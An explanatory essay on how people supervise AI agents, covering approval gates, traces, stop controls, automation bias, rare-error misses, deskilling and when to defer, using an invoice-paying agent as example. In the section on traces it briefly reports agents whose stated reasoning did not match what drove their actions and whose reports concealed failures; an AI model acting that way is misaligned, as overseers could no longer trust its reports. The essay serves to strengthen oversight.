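# Operator procedures for supervising AI systems: verification, approval gates, overrides and avoiding over-reliance

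## Who supervises an AI system and what the work involves

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system produces and does, judging whether it is right, and correcting or halting the system when it is not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes in oversight every way people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system, and observes that nearly all of the burden currently falls on users. Users receive four instructions, in varying words: to check important outputs before using them, to approve risky actions before they happen, to stop the system when it goes wrong, and not to take its answer as final. Following these instructions takes some knowledge of what the system is and where in its work a person can step in.

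### Models, agents and traces

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, a model can only write, so it can answer a question about an invoice but cannot open the ledger or pay anyone.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Most current agents consist of a language model and the ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build such systems, describes a loop in which the harness presents the current state of the task to the model, the model selects an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result.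 Most of these actions are tool calls, in which the model writes structured text that names a tool and fills in the details ("look up supplier 4471"), and the harness executes the call. The harness also limits which tools the model can reach, how many steps it can take and how much it can spend.

The trace records the agent's steps, tool uses and stated reasons. An operator should trust the record of tool calls more than the reasons. The harness logs each tool call when it happens, but the reasons are text generated by the model. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which an agent's written reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions, or in which its reports concealed failures. A trace is therefore good evidence that an agent changed an account number at 10:42, for example, but much weaker evidence of why it did so.

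### An agent that pays suppliers

For example, a wholesaler that receives several hundred invoices a month might buy an AI agent from a software firm to process them. The agent reads each invoice as it arrives by email, finds the matching order, and prepares the payment. It can also edit the supplier's record, including the bank account number, because suppliers sometimes change banks. A clerk in the accounts department supervises the agent.

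The agent's permission to edit bank details is convenient, but it also makes possible an old fraud in which someone poses as a supplier and sends an invoice with a new account number. Suppose a fake invoice for €18,400 arrives in the name of a paper supplier. The agent reads it, matches it to a real order, prepares the payment and proposes to update the account number.

The clerk must first verify the amount and the account number. Both are critical outputs, meaning outputs that could cause serious or irreversible harm if they were wrong and someone used them. The clerk can check the amount against the order and the delivery note. The account number is harder to check, because comparing it with the invoice would catch a misread digit but not a forged invoice. The clerk therefore has to ring the supplier on a number the company already had.

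While the clerk does this, the agent must wait. The approval gate prevents it from saving the new number or releasing the money until an authorised person agrees.

Suppose nobody at the supplier answers the phone, and the agent has attached the note "change confirmed by supplier email" to its proposal. The note sounds convincing, but it is based on the email that is in doubt. People tend to favour a machine's suggestion even over contrary evidence, but the duty not to defer means that the clerk can and should refuse the change despite the note. This refusal is an override, which is a decision to disregard, replace or reverse a particular output or action.

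The clerk also has a duty to stop the agent when refusing one change at a time is no longer enough. Suppose a large supplier redesigns its invoices, and the agent misreads the new layout and begins to overwrite account numbers across dozens of records. The clerk needs a stop control that works even if the agent does not respond to instructions. Afterwards, the clerk has to find out which records are wrong and which payments have already been sent.

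### Three meanings of "operator"

Several parties stand around this agent, and the word "operator" can refer to almost any of them.

AI laboratories use the term "operator" for their business customers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, defines operators as the companies and individuals that access the model through a programming interface, typically to build products. They are often not watching the conversation as it happens. In the wholesaler's case, the operator in this sense is the software firm, which wrote the agent's standing instructions and may never see an invoice. An AI can also fill the role. When one copy of Claude directs others as subagents, Anthropic treats the directing copy as their operator or user.

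European law defines "operator" more broadly. In *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, an operator is any provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, explains that this broad term lets legislators write common provisions for everyone in the chain and still attach separate duties to each role. The software firm and the wholesaler are both operators, but the clerk, an employee working under the wholesaler's authority, is not. The Commission's text of *Article 14*, on the oversight of high-risk systems, refers to people in the clerk's position as "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

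The third meaning is the oldest. In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, the operator is the person at the controls, such as a pilot or a technician in the control room of a power station. From here on, "operator" means only the person who supervises an AI system while it works, because only a person at the controls can carry out the four instructions. The organisation that builds the system and supplies it to others is the provider. The organisation that uses the system in its own work, and employs or appoints the operators, is the deployer. So the software firm is the provider, the wholesaler is the deployer and the clerk is the operator.

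Some cases fit less neatly. A self-employed bookkeeper who runs the same agent for her own business is both deployer and operator. A programmer who gives a coding agent a task and then approves its commands is both user and operator. Mitchell and colleagues see a difficulty in this double role, because the person who wants the task finished is also supposed to slow it down. A finance director who requires approval for every payment above €10,000 but never looks at a payment acts for the deployer and is not an operator. An agent that reviews another agent's proposals is not an operator either, even if its reviews are useful, because it is itself a system for a person to supervise.

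### The cycle of supervision

Researchers described this kind of work long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983) found that automated industrial processes left the operator two general tasks: to monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, to take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge thought designers had given these remaining tasks little thought, so the operator could end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In *Automation*, Sheridan divides supervision into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience.

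For an AI system at work, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The system produces an output or proposes an action.
2. The operator checks it.
3. The operator approves or refuses.
4. The operator watches what follows.
5. If something goes wrong, the operator overrides the particular output or action, or stops the system.
6. The operator reports what happened to whoever can correct the cause.

Sheridan's planning and programming come before the first step, when somebody decides what the agent is for and what it may access or change. Learning from experience depends on the last step, which is easy to skip. A clerk who corrects the same misread tax number every week without reporting it has handled each invoice properly, but the provider still doesn't know about the fault. For step 5, Bainbridge's "take over" means that somebody at the wholesaler must still know how to pay a supplier by hand.

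The timing of the check in this cycle depends on what the system hands over at step 1. Some outputs only inform a human decision, as when the agent reports that an invoice looks like a duplicate. A wrong report has no effect until a person acts on it, so the check can happen at any time before then. Other systems act on their own. If the agent can send the payment itself, a check afterward helps only if someone can still recover the money.

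For supervision, the difference between a proposal and an action depends on what happens if nobody does anything. A payment that sits in a queue until the clerk releases it is still a proposal, but one that goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk cancels it is an action, even if the screen looks the same. The change of bank details is easy to misjudge. No money moves when the agent saves the new number, and anyone can type the old one back in, but every later payment to that supplier goes to the new account.

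Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Only 0.8% of the actions, though still about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. But the researchers could examine each call only in isolation, without the sequence it belonged to, and an edit to a supplier's record may well look reversible when seen alone.

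### Approving every step, or monitoring and intervening

An operator can supervise an agent by approving each action before it happens, or by letting the agent run, watching it, and intervening when needed. Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show people moving from the first method towards the second as they gain experience. Users have to approve each action by default, but they can turn this setting off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more of the agent's turns (a turn is the work between a person's prompt and the agent's next halt), around 9% compared with 5% for people who had completed about ten sessions.

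Anthropic interprets this as a change of method rather than neglect, since new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users step in when something needs redirecting. That is plausible, but not every interruption catches an error. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% came because the person had enough help to carry on alone. The study does not count the errors that passed without an interruption, so it gives no catch rate, the share of wrong outputs or dangerous actions that the operator detects. Without that rate, it is impossible to tell whether experienced users supervise better or just differently.

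On the public programming interface, where other companies run their own agents, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement. The figure was lower, at 67%, in highly complex tasks, which are the hardest to follow. Anthropic's researchers suggest that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is surely part of the reason.

A deployer can combine these methods. Zhou and colleagues list three common patterns. The agent can pause for approval before a consequential action, act and have a person review the result before the work continues, or run alone until a risk signal halts it and alerts a person. The wholesaler could use all three. The clerk would approve every change of bank details and every release of money, review each day's matched invoices in one sitting, and otherwise step in only when the agent stops because an amount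 differs from the order.

Monitoring works only if the operator has time to intervene. If the bank executes a transfer within seconds, the operator has to approve it before the agent sends it. The operator also cannot rely on the agent to ask for help when it should. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

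### Longer tasks and teams of agents

The job has quickly become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic cited an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By late 2026, agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Longer tasks give the operator more to read and fewer decisions to make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred, and produced about 2,400 words of output. A typical session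 had about four prompts, or nearly 10,000 words of output. The people with the most expertise in the subject, who are presumably the best placed to notice a mistake, had the most to read, at about 3,200 words per prompt compared with 600 for novices.

Agents also increasingly work in teams. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a practitioner's account of software engineering, describes fleets of agents working in parallel and agents that approve other agents' actions. Mitchell and colleagues note that such teams can fail when one agent does not pass on information that another needs, or the other does not request it. This could easily happen to the wholesaler if it replaced its single agent with three, one to read the invoices, one to match them to orders and one to prepare the payments. Suppose the first agent marks an account number as doubtful because the scan is blurred, and the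 second passes on the number without the mark. The clerk then sees a batch of payments that appears ready for approval, and the doubt is recorded only in the first agent's trace.

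## Over-reliance: why people accept wrong output

An operator checking an output can make two kinds of mistake. They can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | The work goes ahead as it should | Under-reliance: the operator throws away good work |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance: the error goes through | The operator catches the error |

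Whether accepting wrong output does more harm than rejecting correct output depends on the work. In an accounts department, accepting a forged account number and sending €18,400 to a thief is clearly worse than refusing a genuine change of bank and leaving a supplier waiting for its money. But a physician who dismisses a correct warning can do as much harm as one who believes a false reassurance.

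### Why one trust score cannot capture both

Asking operators how much they trust a system, or counting how often they accept its proposals, does not measure how well they catch its errors. Suppose the wholesaler's agent proposes 100 changes to supplier records, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. One clerk accepts 81 of the right changes and 9 of the wrong ones. A second clerk accepts all 90 right changes and none of the wrong ones. Both clerks accepted 90 changes, but the first caught only one of the ten errors, while the second caught them all.

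Let *r* be the share of outputs that are right, *a* the share of right outputs that the operator accepts, and *w* the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts. The overall acceptance rate is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*w*. When the system is usually right, we can learn almost nothing about *w* from this rate. If 99% of outputs are right, an operator who goes from catching every error to catching none raises the acceptance rate by only one percentage point.

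Telling people to trust the system less does not solve over-reliance, because a more suspicious clerk rejects more correct output along with more wrong output. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates how readily a person says yes (the criterion) from how well they tell the two kinds of case apart (the sensitivity). A general warning mostly moves the criterion, but the deployer wants better sensitivity.

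An AI assistant can also improve people's accuracy overall while they still over-rely on it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 family physicians and simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses per case, and these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. But when the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time.

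That last figure is less damning when compared with the unassisted consultations. The assistant also ran unseen during those, and when it was wrong, the physicians reached the same wrong answer on their own 38.8% of the time. Hard cases mislead both physicians and software. The remaining difference of 17 points could be due to chance (P = .09). The physicians without the assistant also had no reference books or websites, so its benefit may look larger than it would in a clinic. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

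The best-known case of under-reliance is an older study, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave half of its 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult written cases. The physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians with access didn't do better. Some may have ignored good advice, but poor prompting would produce the same result.

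There is also evidence that people discard good advice. According to Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies on "algorithm aversion" find that people override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do so most. A deployer that tries only to reduce over-reliance can easily cause under-reliance.

### Automation bias, complacency, and errors of commission and omission

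Automation bias and complacency both lead to over-reliance, and writers often use the terms interchangeably, but they need different remedies. An operator with automation bias gives the machine's suggestion more weight than the evidence against it. Complacent operators assume that the system is working and monitor it less closely, or not at all. For example, a clerk who notices that the supplier's name is misspelt on the invoice, and still accepts the agent's note that the change is confirmed, shows automation bias. A clerk who never opens the invoice is complacent, and one possible cause is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. The complacent clerk needs a reason to look at the invoice, but that wouldn't help the first clerk, who has already looked at it.

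The resulting errors also come in two forms. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of machines that interpret electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the machines' wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of the wrong diagnoses led to patients receiving unnecessary drugs.

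In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the system gave no sign that anything was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Ten readers is very few, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with AI errors. Still, the readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as evidence that there was nothing to find.

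Errors of omission are harder for an operator to guard against. Suppose the wholesaler's agent flags every invoice whose amount differs from the order. It won't flag an invoice that matches its order but that the company already paid last month. A clerk who checks only the flagged invoices, however carefully, may pay that invoice twice. An approval gate has the same limit, because it shows only the actions the agent proposes, so the clerk doesn't see what the agent missed.

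### What makes a wrong answer persuasive

One reason is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they meet and tend to adjust it too little. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own. A clerk who reads "matches order 3312" and then opens the order is looking for a match, and will probably find one. Anchoring can also lead people to reject good output. Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians in their study had anchored on their own first impression and then dismissed the model's better one.

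Unlike older automation, language models write fluently, and their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones. A person's clear and confident explanation is some evidence that they know the subject, and readers judge models the same way. Mitchell and colleagues point to studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers similarly treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. NEJM Clinician calls the danger of physicians trusting fluent output the "fluency trap."

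However, it is uncertain how much fluency adds to automation bias. Sánchez found no study that directly tested its effect. In one experiment in the review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. This suggests that at least part of the problem arises with advice from any source that seems competent.

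The effort of checking matters as well. When software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can check it in seconds. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. To check a written diagnosis, however, the physician has to go through much of the reasoning needed to reach one unaided, so the advice saves little work. Sánchez proposes this as the reason why AI has helped doctors detect things but did not help the physicians in Goh and colleagues' study reason. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the clerk's situation rather well. Comparing an amount with an order takes a moment, while ringing a supplier to check an account number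 takes ten minutes and may fail, so the clerk will be most tempted to accept the account number unchecked. If the agent has nearly always been right, doing so can even be a reasonable bet in a single case.

### Rare errors are the easiest to miss

A good system is also harder to check because its errors are rare, and people miss rare targets more often. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005) varied how often a target appeared in the pictures people searched. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the pictures and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them, as reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

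Suppose these rates held for a clerk who checks 10,000 invoices. If the agent got half of them wrong, the clerk would miss 350 of the 5,000 errors. If it got 1% wrong, the clerk would miss 30 of the 100 errors. The more accurate agent is still much better, but a deployer that measured the clerk's catch rate on the less accurate one and assumed it would stay the same would expect 7 missed errors and get 30.

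When targets become rare, people seem to give up the search sooner and demand more evidence before they will say that a target is present. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large shift in the criterion, of about 1.8 standard deviations, towards answering "absent". Sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from a non-target, did not reliably change, so people can still recognise the rare target but are more reluctant to report it. The data did not show a smaller shift among professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because the smaller studies reported more extreme effects, which often means that studies with weak results stayed unpublished.

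Another recent explanation emphasizes attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering caused most misses of the rarer targets. If that is right, shorter sessions should help operators more than stern reminders do.

People are more likely to miss an error when its particular kind is rare, as well as when errors overall are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a clerk who sees misread digits every week but a forged invoice perhaps once in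 several years may be more likely to miss the forgery.

These numbers can't be applied directly to office work, because they come from picture searches in which people decide within seconds. Researchers also often tell laboratory participants after each picture whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback strengthens the effect, presumably because people repeatedly hear that "nothing there" was the correct answer. Operators seldom get such prompt feedback. In some sorting tasks without it, the opposite happens, and people start to count doubtful cases as instances of the thing that has become rare. For example, a clerk who hasn't seen a fraud for a year might begin to find legitimate invoices suspicious.

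Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says that we have little voluntary control over the effect, and that reminding ourselves that the search is important will not remove it. The experiments by Kunar and colleagues had more mixed results. People without medical training searched mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. Participants who were falsely told that they were missing around 40% of the cancers then missed fewer, but they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity did not improve. Signing a pledge to do one's best made no difference in the mammogram task. Emphasising the task's medical importance did reduce misses, which is some evidence against the article's pessimism, although each group had only 20 people. Earlier researchers had tried slowing people down without success, but having two people search the same image did help.

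### Three experiments with wrong advice

Those experiments concern people who search on their own. Researchers have to plant errors on purpose to see how a machine's wrong suggestions affect people, and some of the clearest trials of this kind are in medicine.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

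| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still got most of the misleading cases wrong. Inexperienced readers were also especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how serious a finding was. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the press release of the radiological society that published the study, readers spent less time per image as the session went on, which could be due to complacency or just practice.

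The radiologists never read without a suggestion, so the table only compares right suggestions with wrong ones. Part of each gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave, so the harm from wrong ones must be smaller than the whole gap. The readers may also have taken less care than usual because no patient depended on the readings. Real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40, but the result isn't necessarily too pessimistic, because the work on rare targets suggests that readers might catch a smaller share of errors if they met fewer of them.

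The second experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, was a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan that Qazi and colleagues ran from June to August 2025. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with ordinary reference sources. The researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations given to half the physicians and left the other half's unaltered.

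Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

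The average over six cases understates the harm, because only three cases contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, scores on the cases with errors were around 28 points lower. The physicians who saw errors did worse than colleagues given good advice, but this trial, too, had no group without AI, so it is unknown whether they did worse than they would have alone.

To try to reduce the harm, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time everybody faced three planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light next to each recommendation.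 The rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is encouraging, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much in practice. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case warnings together, so either could have produced the gain. The warnings more likely explain it, because they identify the cases that need attention, while a general figure can only raise or lower a physician's trust in all cases. The score also covered all six cases, so part of the gain could have come from physicians accepting sound advice more readily.

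A more serious doubt is how such a light would perform in daily use, because the researchers wrote and inserted the errors themselves. Other models may find a planted error fairly easily because it is not one a model would make by itself. ChatGPT's real mistakes could well be ones that other models share, and then the light would approve a wrong answer. A physician who had learned to rely on the light would then be worse off than one who never had it.

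### What training and explanations achieve

The 44 physicians were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group to indicate whether they would have lost 14 points or 25 without it. Cusacovich and colleagues read the newer literature as suggesting that training may be part of what lets physicians benefit from a language model. Training may do more against under-reliance than against over-reliance, but the existing trials do not settle this.

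Training probably has limits, because a physician can remember that language models make plausible mistakes and still miss one in a recommendation that looks fine. The physicians who received cues in the follow-up trial had also had AI training, so the 7.6 points came on top of any effect of that training.

An explanation can help an operator find the weak step in a system's reasoning when the reasons refer to things the operator can check, such as a laboratory value or a line in a contract. But the explanation comes from the same system as the answer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can themselves be wrong, can act as anchors, and can increase unearned trust in the system, partly because users rarely study them in detail. Sánchez adds that many tools that explain a model's prediction compute an approximation afterwards, and that two such tools can give contradictory explanations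 of the same prediction. An explanation that is equally persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong raises acceptance in both rows of the table at the start of this section, so it doesn't help the operator tell right answers from wrong ones.

According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested that systems should display their confidence levels and that users should feel accountable for their own decisions. The first idea is close to the 2026 traffic light. The second is plausible, but feeling accountable gives people a reason to check the output without making it easier to check.

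### Losing the skill to check

The discussion so far has treated the operator's ability as fixed, but automation may reduce it. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automation weakens the skill that the remaining human work depends on. The more the machine does, the less the operator practises and the less they know about the current state of the process. Yet the operator must step in when the machine can't handle something, which is likely to be when the work is most difficult.

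Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and doubt. An operator who only watches also loses track of what is happening, and then finds it hard to fix even simple faults. Beginners are most at risk, since they may never learn what they need to know to supervise. Experts are also at risk when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

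They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well, and may train later versions on it. A tired operator approves confident summaries that are easy to skim. A system trained on those approvals would produce more such summaries, giving the next operator even less reason to look closely. They infer this possible loop from related findings, such as evidence that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them. No one has yet measured the effect in operators.

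Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and needs the user to authorise each action as a long plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. These arguments show that the comparison with search engines is weak, but people may still adapt. Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite consists of programmers' own reports of boredom and distance from the code. Some comes from people who used AI to do a task rather than supervising it, such as an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

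The most direct evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopy. They compared only procedures that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). Sánchez reports that the 6-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points and persisted when the researchers adjusted for other differences they had recorded.

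The study was observational, however. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and they had no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. The season or the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods, and once AI was available, doctors may not have chosen at random which patients to examine without it. The fall therefore can't be confidently attributed to lost skill. Sánchez, whose search found no other direct study of the question, treats the result as an early signal.

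Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. It seems more likely that the doctors had grown used to waiting for the mark on the screen and searched less actively when it was gone. Such a habit might be quicker to reverse than a loss of knowledge, though the study did not follow the doctors long enough to show whether it is.

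The distinction matters for staffing. The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had software to help them, so they had a skill to recover. A clerk who joins the wholesaler after the agent arrives, and has only approved invoices it had already matched, has no earlier skill to recover, so a before-and-after comparison of the clerk's work would show no decline.

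## How much weight an AI system's output deserves

An instruction not to take an AI system's answer as final doesn't specify how much weight the operator should give that answer. A clerk who ignored the system altogether would be following the instruction but would lose most of the system's value.

### Authority and evidence

An operator treats an AI system's output as evidence when they weigh it with everything else that bears on the question, and as authoritative when nothing else they know or could find out would change the decision. The two attitudes often lead to the same action. One clerk approves a payment because the agent's match agrees with the delivery note and the usual price, while another approves it because the agent proposed it. The difference shows in their decisions only when something is wrong, but a manager can find it sooner by asking each clerk what would have led them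 to refuse.

An AI system's output can be weak or strong evidence for a claim. Its weight depends on how much more often the output would appear if the claim were true than if it were false, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Suppose an agent attaches the note "change confirmed by supplier email" to 95% of genuine changes of bank details and to 90% of forged ones, because forgers send emails too. The ratio is 95 to 90, or about 1.06. A clerk who put the odds that a change was genuine at 50 to 1 should raise them to about 53 to 1 after seeing the note. Suppose instead that the clerk calls the number on file, and that such calls confirm 98% of genuine changes and 1% of forged ones. That ratio is 98, so a confirmation by phone should raise the same clerk's original odds to 4,900 to 1.

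Some outputs are authoritative because a rule makes them so. At a tennis tournament with electronic line calling, a ball is out if the system calls it out. Players can accept this rule without believing that the system never errs, because it ends disputes quickly. A deployer can adopt a similar rule, such as letting the agent settle any difference under €5 between an invoice and an order, and so decide in advance to accept the errors. An operator who gradually starts accepting every output has not made that decision, and the deployer may not know that this has happened.

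### The argument for deference

There is a respectable argument for simply doing what the system proposes:

1. The system is more accurate than the operator.
2. The operator cannot tell the system's errors from its successes.
3. So when the operator overrides the system, accuracy falls.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that the operator cannot tell errors from successes. If that is strictly true, the operator overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate. With a system that is right 95% of the time, 95 of every 100 overrides would replace a right output with a wrong one, and at most five would correct an error. Overriding at random lowers accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time.

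Real operators do better than chance. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 outputs, changes 4% of the right ones to wrong answers, catches 40% of the wrong ones, and corrects 80% of those.

| | System right 95% of the time | System right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs before review | 950 | 800 |
| Right outputs the operator spoils | 38 | 32 |
| Wrong outputs the operator catches | 20 | 80 |
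| Wrong outputs the operator replaces correctly | 16 | 64 |
| Right outputs after review | 928 | 832 |

The same person with the same skill makes the better system worse by 22 cases and the weaker system better by 32.

For the general condition, let *r* again be the share of outputs that are right. Let *s* be the share of right outputs the operator spoils, *c* the catch rate, and *k* the share of caught errors that the operator replaces correctly. Review raises accuracy when

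(1 − *r*)*ck* > *rs*, or equivalently *ck*/*s* > *r*/(1 − *r*).

The left side of the second form describes the operator, and the right side is the odds that the system is right. In the example, *ck*/*s* is 0.32/0.04, or 8, so odds of 19 to 1 (95%) are too high for this operator but odds of 4 to 1 (80%) are not. The two sides are equal when *r* = *ck*/(*ck* + *s*), which is about 89% here.

The formula doesn't include the operator's accuracy when working alone. That accuracy matters indirectly, since someone who is good at a task is probably also good at noticing wrong answers. But an operator who is less accurate than the system can still improve its results by intervening in the right cases.

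The condition gets harder to meet as systems improve. If the system is right 99% of the time, the operator in the example can spoil no more than about one right output in 310 and still meet it. Since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, *c* would probably fall as well. Overriding only on stronger evidence would help. If the operator then caught half as many errors but spoiled a quarter as many right outputs, the break-even point would rise from 89% to 94%.

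### Testing the premises

A system's accuracy is an average over many cases, given the information it had. An operator who knows a relevant fact that the system lacked can therefore have good reason to override it. The psychologist Paul Meehl described such a case in 1954. A formula may give a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but nobody should rely on it after hearing that the professor has just broken a leg. Similarly, a clerk may know from a conversation at the counter that a supplier has closed one of its warehouses, so an invoice for a delivery from there can't be right. But research on algorithm aversion suggests that people see such exceptions too often. It helps to ask whether the operator can name the fact, and whether the system already had it.

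Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate with the help of software that scores each case for risk. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores shown with those the software should have produced. Workers' decisions had moved towards the software's recommendations after its introduction, but workers followed a recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

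So these workers could tell wrong scores from correct ones at least some of the time, perhaps because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. In this study, though, the wrong scores were ones the software had miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and this error may be much harder to notice because nothing in the records contradicts it.

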